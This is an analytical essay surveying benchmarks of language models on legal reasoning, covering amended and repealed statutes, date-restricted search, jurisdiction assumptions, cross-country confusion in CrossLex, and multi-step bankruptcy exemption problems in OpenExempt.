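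*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tests models on amended German statutes, using 312 AI-written questions that legal experts accepted. In 115 of them, the amendment came too late for the models to have learned about it. In one, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. Until the end of 2024 the law required a written objection, which an email did not satisfy, but since January 2025 an email has been enough. Working from memory, ChatGPT-5.1 earned full marks for applying the right version on 14% of these 115 questions, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 5%. The models usually applied the old law with confidence, and a reminder could not have helped because they had never learned about the amendments.

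Han, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *LawShift*, found a similar tendency to keep applying established rules in five systems that predict court judgments. They revised legal provisions in 31 ways, for instance by widening the group of people covered, adding a condition or changing the penalty, and compared the predictions before and after. The systems did well when a revision should have made no difference to the case but often failed when it should have changed the outcome, much as a system that ignored every revision would. Language models handled revised penalties better than other changes. All five systems also did worse when a revision was implicit in the wording than when it was explicit, so Han and colleagues suspect that they partly match keywords.

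Prior and colleagues also looked for a preference for recent law as such. They wrote questions that older versions govern, such as one about a police officer who orders a drunk driver's blood test in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful then, but has been lawful since an amendment that August. From memory, Claude Opus 4.5 applied the right version in 15% of the simpler questions of this kind, and ChatGPT-5.2 in 35%. (Claude's figure is low partly because it declined to answer 25 of the 113 questions, as the prompt told it to do when it lacked information.)

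Models scored lower on questions about events before late October 2014 than on questions about later events, as they would if they preferred recent law, but the difference was small and was statistically significant only when they searched the web. Prior and colleagues call their evidence for a built-in recency bias mixed. A model's familiarity with a version of the law explains more of these results than how new that version is, although nobody has yet measured how much each version of a statute appears in a model's training data.

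### How often the wrong version changes the answer

The Civil Code kept much of the older law, so a model that cites it in place of an identical old provision makes an error that a court would correct but that may not harm the client. Huang and colleagues picked provisions with major changes for their multiple-choice test, but they did not select the court cases that way. A score near zero on old-law cases therefore does not mean that the model would get nearly every dispute wrong.

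Thai cases give a better idea of the practical effect. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) gave 13 open models the sections that Thai courts had cited, either as they read on the date of the decision or as they read in September 2026, so the models did not have to recall or find them. Three AI judges graded the answers from 0 to 10 by the rules of the Thai bar examination.

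The models lost an average of 0.25 points when they read the current text of a section that parliament had amended, and 0.79 when parliament had repealed the section and there was no current text to read. The loss on amended sections came from the 428 cases in which the amendment changed the rule, where it averaged 0.45 points. In the other 331 cases the amendment changed only the wording, and the models lost nothing. For example, the family law once divided a couple's property equally between "the man" and "the woman" and now divides it between the spouses, so a model can answer a question about a divorce in 2014 from either text.

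The verdicts changed even less often. Giving the models the right text raised their agreement with the court by 1.6 percentage points in cases where the law had been amended and by 4.5 points where it had been repealed. Most of the improvement was in the reasoning. These averages cover many kinds of dispute, so they are a poor guide to claims that depend on the amended words. In one Thai case, a dead woman's sister claimed her old-age payment. The court refused in 2014 because the law did not list siblings among the heirs. Parliament added them in 2015, so a model that applies the current law would wrongly award the sister the payment.

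Even with the right text, no model in this experiment averaged more than 5.8 out of 10. Most of the legal analysis remains after the governing version has been identified.

### Searching by date

If models cannot recall old law reliably, a search system can supply it. Ordinary search has trouble distinguishing versions of the same provision, but developers can label each version with the dates it was in force and search only those in force on the relevant date.

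Fan and colleagues built such a system, LegalSearch-R1, around a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B. Its collection holds every version of 16 major Chinese statutes. A language model first picks out the date in the question, and the system then searches only the provisions valid at that time. The agent can also search the web for commentary. They trained the agent by reinforcement learning, in which it tried many ways of answering and training strengthened those that led to correct results. It learned to put dates in its searches and made 502 dated queries on the main test, while comparable agents made between 97 and 227.

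In one example, a family disputes an inheritance from the early 2000s. Under the law of that time, a recorded will could not override one certified by a notary. The Civil Code later ended that priority. LegalSearch-R1 found the old rule and answered correctly, while the systems without a date filter applied the Code and gave the opposite answer.

LegalSearch-R1 scored 97 on reciting dated articles, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 63 from memory. This shows that the search finds the right text, since the agent then only has to copy it. On the other six legal tasks in the main test, LegalSearch-R1 averaged about 49 and DeepSeek about 48. That is impressive for such a small model, but almost all of its overall lead over DeepSeek came from recitation.

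The German results are stronger evidence that date-restricted search improves legal answers. When Prior and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.5 search only the provisions in force on the date in the question, it applied the right version in 73% of the simpler old-law questions, up from 15%. DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 12% to 48%. Ordinary web search brought Claude to 63% but DeepSeek only to 15%. Web search worked better for recent events than for older ones, probably because search engines favour current pages.

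In Thailand the benefit was smaller. Searching the law in force on the date of the decision instead of current law raised scores by 0.11 points on amended sections and 0.47 on repealed ones. Akarajaradwong and colleagues attribute the limited benefit to the search tool, which found the sections the court had used only 48% of the time when searching the law from that date, compared with 40% when searching current law. Some of the weaker models hardly used the tool and gained nothing.

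A correct answer does not prove that the search worked, because the model may have remembered it. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (2026), a benchmark of French tax law, therefore checks both the answer and the retrieved text. For a question about the corporate tax rate for 2018, the model must give the correct figure and the system must have retrieved the version of the article that applied then.

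Date filters also depend on someone having recorded when each provision started and stopped applying. De Martim points out that a new law can repeal an old one tacitly, by contradicting it without mentioning it. There may then be no official end date to enter, and de Martim thinks a system should flag such cases for a person to interpret.

The hardest part is choosing the date. Fan and colleagues usually state the year in the question, and Prior and colleagues' system extracts a date from the question. The Thai benchmark uses the date of the court's decision, although parliament had already repealed the statutes in some of its cases by then. Huang and colleagues object that a date filter cannot replace the legal work of deciding which event counts. If the parties to a 2019 contract were still performing it in 2022, a search system could use either date. The Civil Code governs a dispute about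 the 2022 performance, but a filter set to 2019 would hide it.

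## Whose law? Assuming a country and keeping countries apart

Before she sues, Ilse might ask a chatbot, "My espresso machine broke after thirty months. Does the shop have to repair it?" The answer depends on the country, and she has not named one. A careful adviser would ask where she lives and where the shop is. Once she has named Sudland and Norland, the model must keep their sales rules apart. A mistake at either point could leave Ilse believing that she had only two years. Asking where she lives would prevent the model from assuming the wrong country, but not from mixing up the two countries' rules. Researchers have tested these two abilities separately.

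### When nobody names a country

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested what models do when a prompt doesn't name a country. Their 60 prompts are short phrases, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", on subjects where the answer depends heavily on the country. They removed the names of countries, statutes and agencies and wrote every prompt in both English and Mandarin Chinese. Seven models answered the prompts, four from American developers (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese developers (DeepSeek-Chat and two small Qwen models).

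Each model answered every prompt under three conditions: with no added instruction, with an instruction to be helpful, direct and concise, and with an instruction to give only its best answer. A bilingual annotator read all 2,520 answers without knowing which model had written them and recorded whose law each one described. An answer that referred to the IRS, the US tax agency, counted as American even if it never mentioned the United States.

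These are the results for the seven models together:

| Added instruction | English prompt: US law | English prompt: no single country | Chinese prompt: Chinese law | Chinese prompt: no single country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 71.7% | 51.0% | 47.9% |
| Helpful, direct, concise | 25.2% | 73.3% | 45.2% | 53.1% |
| Single best answer | 74.5% | 8.8% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

The 74.5% figure comes from models under pressure to commit. Without that pressure, most answers to English prompts compared several countries or stayed with general principles. About half the answers to Chinese prompts assumed Chinese law, whatever the instruction.

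The language of the prompt mattered more than the developer's home country. When the models had to give a single answer in English, Chinese models assumed US law more often (81.1%) than American ones (69.6%). All seven models leaned in the same direction under every instruction, but to different degrees. Averaged over the three conditions, Gemini 3 Flash assumed US law in 54% of its English answers and GPT-5.4 in 25%.

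Wang and Suresh suggest that the habit comes from training. Much of the English text on the web is American, so "income tax" often appears near the names of American agencies. American raters may also have shaped the models' answers. Wang and Suresh do not claim to have found the cause, because the translated prompts also differ in wording and companies may add instructions that outsiders cannot see.

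The Chinese prompts gave models some reason, beyond the language itself, to assume Chinese law. The prompt about administrative appeals uses the term *xingzheng fuyi*, which is also the name of the procedure in China's Administrative Reconsideration Law. The prompts are also in simplified characters, which mainland China uses and Taiwan and Hong Kong generally do not.

The labels don't distinguish a reply that opens with "Assuming you live in the United States" from one that describes US law without saying so, although the difference matters to users. They also don't record whether the model asked for the country. Otherwise they seem fairly reliable, since a second annotator relabelled 150 of the answers and agreed on 83% of them. Another limitation is that the prompts read like encyclopedia headings, for which a general overview is a sensible reply. Someone with a real problem usually gives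 details, and a currency or the name of a benefit may reveal the country.

*WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used 3,077 English questions that people had put to chatbots. It checked, among other things, whether a model fell back on American laws, institutions or norms when nothing in the question indicated a country. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 9.1% of cases on average without web search and in 13.1% with it. Only Gemini did significantly better with search. Search is not an obvious remedy, because a search for "minimum wage" also needs a country.

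The rate is lower than Wang and Suresh's 23.6%, but the two are hard to compare. Only 247 of the questions concern law, and many of the others, such as which foods are high in protein, have much the same answer everywhere. Ceron and colleagues also used a language model to judge the answers. When they compared its judgments with those of human annotators, it had missed about a quarter of the failures.

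### When assuming a country is reasonable

A model that asked for the country before every answer would be tiresome, so it is sometimes better to assume one. Suppose 60 of every 100 people who ask about faulty goods in Ilse's language live in Norland, and 40 in Sudland. A model that always assumes Norland without saying so gives 40 people the wrong law. If it begins its answer with "In Norland", most of those 40 can notice the mistake and correct it, and the other 60 only have two extra words to read. Asking first also protects anyone who would have overlooked those two words, but it makes all 100 people send another message.

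How much this matters depends on the subject. The assumption would do no harm if both countries gave buyers two years, but when a wrong answer might lead someone to miss a court deadline, avoiding it is worth an extra message.

By this reasoning, assuming Chinese law for a question in simplified Chinese is easier to defend than assuming US law for a question in English, which people speak in dozens of countries. But it gives the wrong law to a Chinese student in Germany who asks in Chinese about a German rental contract. Wang and Suresh stress that immigrants and students abroad often ask in the language they are most comfortable in, and that people who know little about local institutions are the least likely to spot a foreign rule. They cite a Canadian business magazine that described accountants correcting AI tax advice based on American rules. Language gave no clue to the country in that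 case, because English is common to both.

Wang and Suresh want a model to answer for the country the user gives. If the user hasn't given one, the model should ask or briefly warn that the rules vary. If it assumes a country, it should name that country at the start. They have not tested any of this on users, and they acknowledge that frequent questions could burden the people they want to help.

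One question will not always be enough. If the model asks Ilse where she lives, she will answer "Sudland", which doesn't reveal that the shop is in Norland. If the country is the United States or Australia, the model may also need the state.

### Knowing some places better than others

Naming the place helps only if the model knows its law. For *Place Matters* (2025), Curran, Sporne and colleagues took 100 problems about housing, work, family, crime and traffic from Reddit posts. They removed any sign of where each problem had happened and set it in Los Angeles, London and Sydney in turn. They asked three models from late 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to answer the question, cite a specific provision and summarise it. Two lawyers then compared the summaries with the real provisions.

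The summary was at least partly wrong in 45% of cases for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. It had major errors in 24%, 37% and 46% of cases, respectively. One question asked what happens to a criminal case if the defendant flees before the final hearing. For Sydney, a model cited a provision as letting the court issue an arrest warrant, but the provision is about offenders who say that a parole decision against them was based on false information.

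The models rarely invented a whole statute. Usually the statute existed, but the section did not exist or had different contents.

Error rates varied at least as much within Australia as between countries. When the models cited the Fair Work Act, a national employment law, 39% of the summaries contained an error. When they cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney, every summary did. On employment questions overall, the models did about as well for Sydney (41% wrong) as for Los Angeles (43%).

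Curran and colleagues suspect that models learn a law better when more people have written about it online, which would favour national laws and populous states. They could not check this because they had no access to the training data. The way the law is organised may also matter. California keeps much of its law in a few large codes, and the models cited only 37 different laws for Los Angeles, compared with 62 for Sydney and 78 for London. Organisation cannot be the whole explanation, because the models did better for London than for Sydney.

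These are old models, but newer ones still don't know a named country's law reliably. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 recent models on 1,042 questions without internet access. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. When the models had to write their own answers, none scored above 0.45 for correctness on a scale from 0 to 1, and only about half of the provisions they cited were right. A high multiple-choice score can therefore overstate how well a model would advise someone. The study tested no other country in the same way, so its results do not show whether Colombians get worse answers than Americans.

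### The same facts under three laws

A benchmark can cover many countries without testing whether models confuse them. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) has models classify court decisions from France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania by features such as the type of court or the form of the decision. The decision itself often contains the answer. A simple keyword search classified 96% of the Dutch decisions correctly by form, and when the researchers masked the telltale words, one model's accuracy on that task fell from 100% to 52%. No question requires models to compare two countries' laws, so even the masked version tests how well they read court documents.

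*CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested the comparison directly, with 6,149 questions about the law of China, California and Germany. It covers 55 legal issues that arise in all three places, from contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law. Each issue has seven sets of facts that give no hint of a country.

In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China, the contract may depend on whether the child's guardian ratifies it. In California, the child may be able to cancel it. In Germany, it may need a legal representative's consent beforehand or approval afterwards. CrossLex turns facts like these into three tasks:

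- **One country.** The question names a jurisdiction, and the model picks the right conclusion for it. For Germany, it must recognise that the parent's consent or approval matters.
- **A combined answer.** Each option gives a conclusion for all three places, and the model must pick the option in which all three are right.
- **Matching.** The model receives a list of possible conclusions, some of them wrong, and must assign one to each place.

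The table shows results for five of the 17 models. The citation score is an F1 score, given as a percentage, that compares the legal provisions a model cites with the ones that legal reviewers approved.

| Model | One country: answers | Combined: answers | Matching: answers | One country: citations | Combined: citations | Matching: citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 | 60.0 | 39.3 | 18.7 |
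| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 | 46.1 | 49.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 | 60.6 | 52.1 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 99.6 | 71.8 | 60.6 | 49.8 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1 | 97.0 | 27.6 | 52.2 | 29.7 | 25.8 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models can identify plausible conclusions but often fail to match each one to the right legal system. They call this failure a "binding gap".

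The high scores on combined answers are weaker evidence of ability than they look. Someone who knows only Chinese law can rule out every option with a wrong conclusion for China, and may have only one left. The small model Qwen3-8B probably benefited from this. On single-country questions it was right 94.8% of the time for China, 89.6% for California and 57.1% for Germany. If it had needed all three answers independently, it would have chosen the right combination about 49% of the time, but it scored 89.2%.

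Matching offers fewer shortcuts of this kind, so some drop is to be expected. It also makes similar laws harder to tell apart. In the example of the 16-year-old, the Chinese and German conclusions both depend on an adult's approval, and a model could interpret both correctly and still swap them.

Citations were poor even when the answers were right. No model's citation score on single-country questions exceeded 68%. Supplying legal texts from a keyword search improved some answers but barely raised the score that requires both a correct answer and good citations. Training small models on CrossLex questions helped much more.

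### Confused countries or lost answers?

Yang and colleagues do not explain why GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so much worse at matching than Claude Opus 4.8, although all three had nearly perfect scores on the other tasks. Several details suggest that much of the drop comes from missing or unreadable answers.

GPT-5.6 was right about China in 47.6% of the matching questions, about California in 46.6% and about Germany in 50.7%, and it got all three right in 43.7%. If all four figures cover the same questions, few answers were partly correct, and GPT-5.6 got all three places wrong at least 42% of the time. For Gemini the minimum is 48%. This pattern is odd, because a model that confuses two places will usually still get the third one right. An empty reply, or one that the scoring program could not read, would produce this pattern.

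The citation scores fit the same explanation. Yang and colleagues score citations separately from answers, so a model that mixes up its conclusions can still earn credit for citing the right laws. From the combined task to matching, the citation scores of GPT-5.6 and Gemini fell by about half, almost as much as their answer scores, while Claude's hardly changed. If about half of the replies from GPT-5.6 and Gemini were lost, and the rest cited the law as well as before, GPT-5.6 would be right in about 90% of its readable answers and Gemini in a little over 80%, compared with Claude's score of 87%.

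The low scores are even more surprising given how Yang and colleagues filtered the questions. They kept a question only if GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro all gave the same answer and cited acceptable sources. Two legally trained reviewers then checked each remaining question. This filter removes many hard questions, which helps explain the nearly perfect scores on the first two tasks. It should have made the matching questions easier too, but GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed most of them, although their immediate predecessors had passed them.

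Scoring faults this large do happen. An earlier version of *Multi-Legal-Bench* marked answers wrong if they contained accents or other diacritics, which lowered reported accuracy on one Czech task by up to 90 percentage points. Yang and colleagues plan to release their materials once the paper is accepted, and anyone could then count the empty and unreadable replies.

Lost answers do not account for every model's drop. Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, kept most of its citation score in the matching task, and many of its answers were partly right. It chose the correct conclusion for California 77.8% of the time, for Germany 66.0% and for China 42.4%, after scoring about 95% or more for each on single-country questions. Qwen3.7-Max also cited the law almost as well as before, but got only 71.8% of the matching questions completely right. These two models probably mixed up countries, or at least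 struggled to tell similar conclusions apart. Even Claude assigned at least one conclusion wrongly in 13% of the questions, which would be a serious error rate in a memo for a company that sells in all three places.

### Research across several states

Lawyers often need the law of several jurisdictions at once. Vals AI's *VLAIR* report of October 2025 tested ChatGPT and three specialist legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) on about 200 questions of US law. A group of lawyers answered the same questions without generative AI. Accuracy counted for 50% of each score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and presentation for 10%. The products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%.

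Fourteen questions required the law of more than one jurisdiction, and average scores on these were 14 points lower. Only ChatGPT showed no drop. With so few questions, one failure has a large effect on the average. Counsel Stack timed out on a question that covered all 50 states. For a product that usually scores about 76%, a zero on one of 14 questions lowers the average by more than five points.

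That question asked how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. The reference answer was three, namely Colorado, Maryland and New York. Colorado's repeal of its law took effect on 1 July 2025, the month Vals AI collected the answers. ChatGPT found the two states whose laws were still in force but cited only an article about them. None of the specialist tools mentioned Colorado or its repeal, and the lawyers scored 55%. The question was hard because it required searching 50 bodies of law and checking the date of each result. It did not require deciding which state's law governed a dispute, and the prompts told the products which jurisdictions to search.

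One of those instructions accidentally named the wrong jurisdiction for its question. The lawyers and three of the four products noticed the error and answered under the correct law. Vals AI excluded the question from the scores. A single question proves little, but this one shows that AI products can reject a jurisdiction that does not fit, even when the user supplies it.

### Choosing between two laws

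Once the model has learned where Ilse and the shop are, the facts point to two countries, and it must decide which one's law applies, as a court in Sudland would have to. None of these tests covers that decision, because Wang and Suresh withhold the country, while CrossLex and the city comparison supply it.

Posner and Saran tested that decision with a problem about a car accident connected to more than one US state. They varied where the accident happened, which can change the correct result, whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic, which should make no legal difference, and whether the choice of law followed a rule or a standard. A typical American rule is to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. Under a standard, the judge has to decide which state is most closely connected to the dispute by weighing such things as where the drivers live and where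 each was injured.

GPT-5 made no mistakes under either approach, though a standard leaves more room for sympathy and so might be expected to cause more. The 61 federal judges who had faced the same problem reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, according to the University of Chicago Law School.

The experiment covers one accident under American law. Its design also settles which outcome counts as correct. That is easier to accept for a rule than for a standard that requires judges to weigh connections. The experiment presented the case as a choice-of-law problem, so it did not test whether GPT-5 would notice the issue unprompted. The bankruptcy problems of Servantez and colleagues also require choosing between states, but that choice depends mostly on counting days of residence.

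In Europe, a model must also use the Brussels I regulation to work out which court can hear the case. Linna and Linna consider dividing the work between several AI agents: one to find the court, one to find the law and one to review the result. Each agent would still have to interpret terms such as "habitual residence", so a mistake about where someone lives could cause errors in all three.

A fuller test could give a model Ilse's story without mentioning choice of law, then change one fact at a time. If Kaffa advertises in Sudland, Sudland's law governs and she has three years. If Kaffa sells only within Norland and Ilse ordered the machine while on holiday there, Norland's law would normally govern, and her two years would have run out. The model should reverse its answer when these facts change, and keep it when only the language of her question changes.

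## How many facts and rules can a model combine?

Before a court can choose between two laws, it must have the power to hear the case. In the United States that power can depend on a few simple facts, so it makes a convenient first test of whether a model can combine them. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) includes several such tests among its 162 legal tasks.

Six of the tasks concern diversity jurisdiction, which lets federal courts hear some disputes under state law. No plaintiff may be a citizen of the same state as any defendant, and more than $75,000 must be at stake. One plaintiff may add together several claims against the same defendant, but two plaintiffs may not pool theirs. In one problem, Noah from Idaho and Elijah from Connecticut each sue Theodore from Wyoming for $57,000 over medical malpractice and $16,000 over legal malpractice. Each plaintiff's claims total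 $73,000, so the federal court cannot hear the case under diversity jurisdiction. A model that pools the two plaintiffs' claims gets $146,000 and wrongly concludes that it can.

Guha and colleagues expect first-year law students to solve these problems perfectly, but the models of 2023 did not. Some wrote that $50,000 is more than $75,000. GPT-3.5 decided that two people failed the diversity test because they came from different states, which is what the test requires. Another task concerns personal jurisdiction, a court's power over a particular defendant. In one problem, a Texan visiting Louisiana buys a bicycle from a man who runs a bike shop, and sues him in Louisiana after the seat explodes. Claude-1 relied partly on the man living in Louisiana, although the facts did not include where he lived.

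Across all the tasks that required an explanation of how a rule applied, including some on trademarks and evidence, GPT-4 averaged 82.2% for correctness, Claude-1 61.4% and GPT-3.5 58.5%. Scores on the whole benchmark have since levelled off. The top score on Vals AI's *LegalBench Benchmark* was 83.6% in spring 2025. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026) with 88.6%, and GPT-5 scored 86.0%.

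These overall scores combine many kinds of task, so they do not measure how well today's models handle court jurisdiction. They are also a weak guide to performance on longer problems. GPT-4.1 and o3 are less than a point apart on the 2026 table, at 83.1% and 83.8%, but on the hardest bankruptcy problems in OpenExempt, o3 scored 0.41 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.24.

### The 730-day rule

People who file for bankruptcy in the United States generally have to give up property to pay their creditors, but exemptions let them keep some of it, such as a car up to a certain value. Each state has its own list of exemptions, and there is also a federal list. Under section 522 of the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy*, the choice depends on the debtor's domicile, meaning their permanent home:

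1. If the debtor's domicile was in a single state for the whole of the 730 days before filing, that state's law applies.
2. If not, the law that applies is that of the place where the debtor was domiciled for the 180 days before those 730 days, or for the largest part of them.
3. The debtor may choose the federal list instead, unless the state from the first two steps has opted out of it.
4. If the domicile requirement leaves the debtor with no exemptions at all, the federal list becomes available again.

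The last two steps form a short chain of exceptions. Most states have opted out (McCune, 2014), so the third step often removes the choice.

The rule used to be simpler. It depended on where the debtor had lived during the 180 days before filing, as the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Kansas explains. Congress lengthened the period in 2005, mainly to stop people from moving to a generous state shortly before going bankrupt.

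One OpenExempt problem concerns Megha and Dalia Joshi, a couple who moved from Arizona to Wisconsin in September 2021 and filed for bankruptcy on 7 March 2024. The 730 days run from 8 March 2022 to 6 March 2024. The Joshis had their home in Wisconsin throughout, so Wisconsin law applies and the 180-day test is not needed. Wisconsin has not opted out, so they may choose between its list and the federal one.

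If they had moved in June 2022 instead, they would have spent the first three months of the 730 days in Arizona, so they would not have lived in one state for the whole period. They would also have lived in Arizona for the 180 days before that period, from 9 September 2021 to 7 March 2022. Arizona law would therefore apply under the rule, even though they would have lived in Wisconsin for more than a year and a half when they filed.

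Arizona has opted out, but this may not limit the Joshis to Arizona's list. The opt-out, in the Arizona Legislature's *33-1133. Other exemption laws*, applies to "residents of this state", and they no longer live there. In *Memorandum Decision*, Marlar (2012), a bankruptcy judge in Arizona, dealt with a couple who had moved to Massachusetts five weeks before filing. He held that Arizona reserved its own exemptions for residents too, so the couple had no state exemptions and could use the federal list.

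On that reading, moving nine months later would leave the Joshis with only federal law, instead of a choice between Wisconsin and federal law. Other courts might disagree. As Marlar acknowledges, some courts also ask whether a state's exemptions cover property outside the state, and a minority hold that federal law overrides a state's limits on who may use its exemptions.

### Five linked tasks

OpenExempt turns this area of law into five tasks, each of which builds on the one before:

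1. Identify which lists of exemptions the debtor may use.
2. Match each possession to every exemption that could cover it.
3. Work out how much of each possession's value each exemption could protect.
4. Calculate the smallest total value that would remain unprotected under each available list.
5. Choose the best list and write a schedule assigning exemptions and dollar amounts to each possession.

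In the first task, the model must determine which state's law applies before considering whether that state has opted out of the federal list. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of West Virginia prescribes the same order. In one problem, a man moves from Pennsylvania to Arizona in February 2024 and files for bankruptcy that July. The correct answer is Pennsylvania or federal law. A model that starts from his current home will choose Arizona and may then wrongly rule out the federal list.

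The last two tasks require the model to consider the possessions together. Suppose a debtor owns a ring and a canoe, each worth $1,000. One exemption protects $1,000 of jewellery and another protects $1,000 of anything. Either exemption could cover the ring, but using the general one for it leaves the canoe to the creditors. A model can therefore correctly identify which exemptions could cover each possession and still produce a bad schedule.

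Servantez and colleagues put the exemption laws in the prompt, whereas TALD-Bench required models to recall the law. The exemptions come from the federal list and the laws of Arizona, Illinois, Oregon, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Legal experts labelled more than 500 possessions with the exemptions that apply, and a program combined these possessions into 9,765 problems and calculated the answers.

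The problems leave out provisions with subjective standards and exemptions that depend on things like disability or profession, both of which occur in real bankruptcies. They also present each change of home as a fact, though in a real case the parties may dispute whether someone moved permanently.

Some of the right answers may still be in doubt after this pruning. Servantez and colleagues describe an opt-out as something a state either has or lacks. If their answer key lists only Arizona's exemptions for former Arizona residents, Marlar's answer would count as wrong.

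### Scores at three levels of difficulty

The table shows F1 scores for the first and last tasks. A dollar amount counts as correct if it is within 5% of the right figure.

| Model | Available lists: basic | Available lists: intermediate | Available lists: advanced | Final schedule: basic | Final schedule: intermediate | Final schedule: advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.884 | 0.743 | 0.612 | 0.933 | 0.744 | 0.404 |
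| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.943 | 0.753 | 0.605 | 0.938 | 0.714 | 0.518 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.940 | 0.743 | 0.625 | 0.805 | 0.476 | 0.255 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.955 | 0.714 | 0.588 | 0.777 | 0.538 | 0.240 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.596 | 0.480 | 0.386 | 0.569 | 0.136 | 0.033 |

No model scored above 0.63 on any of the five tasks at the advanced level. Unreadable answers were too rare to explain these scores. They made up 0.75% of answers across all models, and GPT-5 produced only two in the whole benchmark.

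The scores for available lists are F1 scores, which give partial credit, so they can be higher than the share of problems a model got completely right. A model that answers "federal and Wisconsin" when the right answer is "federal and Pennsylvania" scores 0.5. If every wrong answer earned half credit, GPT-5's score of 0.61 would mean it got about 22% of the problems completely right.

GPT-5 did better on the basic schedule than on the basic choice of lists, although the schedule comes later. This can happen because the schedule needs only the best list. If the best list is the federal one, a model can choose the wrong state and still protect the debtor's property as well as the law allows.

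The levels do not show which kind of difficulty causes the decline, because several things change at once. A basic problem has a single debtor, two possessions, two or three residences and the laws of two states. An advanced one has a married couple, six to eight possessions, five residences, the laws of all five states, and some irrelevant facts and opinions.

The scores also date from mid-2025 and probably understate what current models can do. The version Servantez and colleagues published in July 2026 still covers 13 models, and nobody seems to have published results for newer ones. LegalBench cannot substitute for those results, because GPT-5 is already within three points of the top there.

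### More residences, more possessions

Other tests in OpenExempt change one thing at a time. In one, the model decides which lists are available to debtors with one to five residences. GPT-5 scored 1.00 with one residence, 0.93 with two, 0.85 with three, 0.69 with four and 0.67 with five. Scores for all six models in the reasoning group fell in a similar pattern, and each model lost at least 0.145 between three residences and four.

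The drop with each extra residence may come from applying a second test as well as from keeping track of a longer history. Someone who has lived in one state throughout needs only the 730-day test. The more often people move, the more likely they are to need the 180-day test too, and they may have had more than one home during that period.

With five residences, nine of the 13 models scored between 0.65 and 0.71, which is odd because some of them are far apart on other tasks. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.68, slightly more than GPT-5, but when the two had to write a schedule for eight possessions, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.18 and GPT-5 scored 0.91.

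If models were losing track of dates, the stronger ones should have done better. They may all have misread the same part of the rule, or read it differently from the answer key in a kind of case that arises mainly in long histories. Servantez and colleagues have released the problems and solutions, so someone could check whether the models missed the same ones. Until someone does, the fall at four residences is weak evidence of a general limit on how many facts a model can combine.

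The test with more possessions supports that caution. Servantez and colleagues kept the number of residences at two and raised possessions from two to eight, which greatly increases the number of ways to divide the exemptions. Most of the models handled eight possessions poorly, but the best ones at the time handled them well. On the final schedule, GPT-5 fell only from 0.95 to 0.91 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 0.95 to 0.92, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 0.80 to 0.50 and GPT-4.1 from 0.61 to 0.18.

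### Irrelevant facts and opinions

The Joshis' problem contains two distractions. Megha spends 28 days in Arizona on a boating course, which does not change her permanent home. The couple's papers also include an $8,150 savings account in the debtor's name, but the money belongs to a 14-year-old nephew. Other problems contain opinions with no legal force about what the debtor may keep.

All six reasoning models scored slightly higher at choosing the available lists when the problems included irrelevant facts, and GPT-5's score rose from 0.79 to 0.84. Servantez and colleagues suggest that the extra material may prompt more careful analysis, though the problems containing irrelevant facts may also have been a little easier.

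The final schedule was another matter:

| Model | No distractions | Irrelevant facts | Opinions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.844 | 0.529 | 0.742 | 0.450 |
| o3 | 0.876 | 0.148 | 0.765 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.870 | 0.639 | 0.758 | 0.701 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.611 | 0.305 | 0.450 | 0.347 |

Servantez and colleagues conclude that models can ignore a distraction in a simple task but make errors when the same distraction appears in a complex one. This conclusion does not fit the fourth task very well. Finding the smallest unprotected total takes much the same calculation as writing the schedule, but irrelevant facts lowered o3's score on the fourth task only from 0.87 to 0.76 and barely changed GPT-5's.

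The tasks may instead differ in how clearly they expose a mistake. The Joshis own little, so their exemptions may exceed the value of everything they have. A model that wrongly protects the nephew's account too would still report the correct unprotected total, which is zero. The mistake would show in the schedule, and less clearly in the matching task, where the score is averaged over the possessions. If this explanation is right, the models were including the nephew's money in every task, and they got credit on the simpler ones anyway.

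The mistake matters even if the total is right, because a debtor who lists a nephew's savings as their own has filed an inaccurate statement with the court.

### Errors that carry over

Servantez and colleagues use the term propagation error for error caused by a model's earlier mistakes, such as choosing the wrong state. Stage error is the error that remains when the earlier steps are right. They separate the two by putting correct answers to earlier steps in the prompt and measuring how much the error changes.

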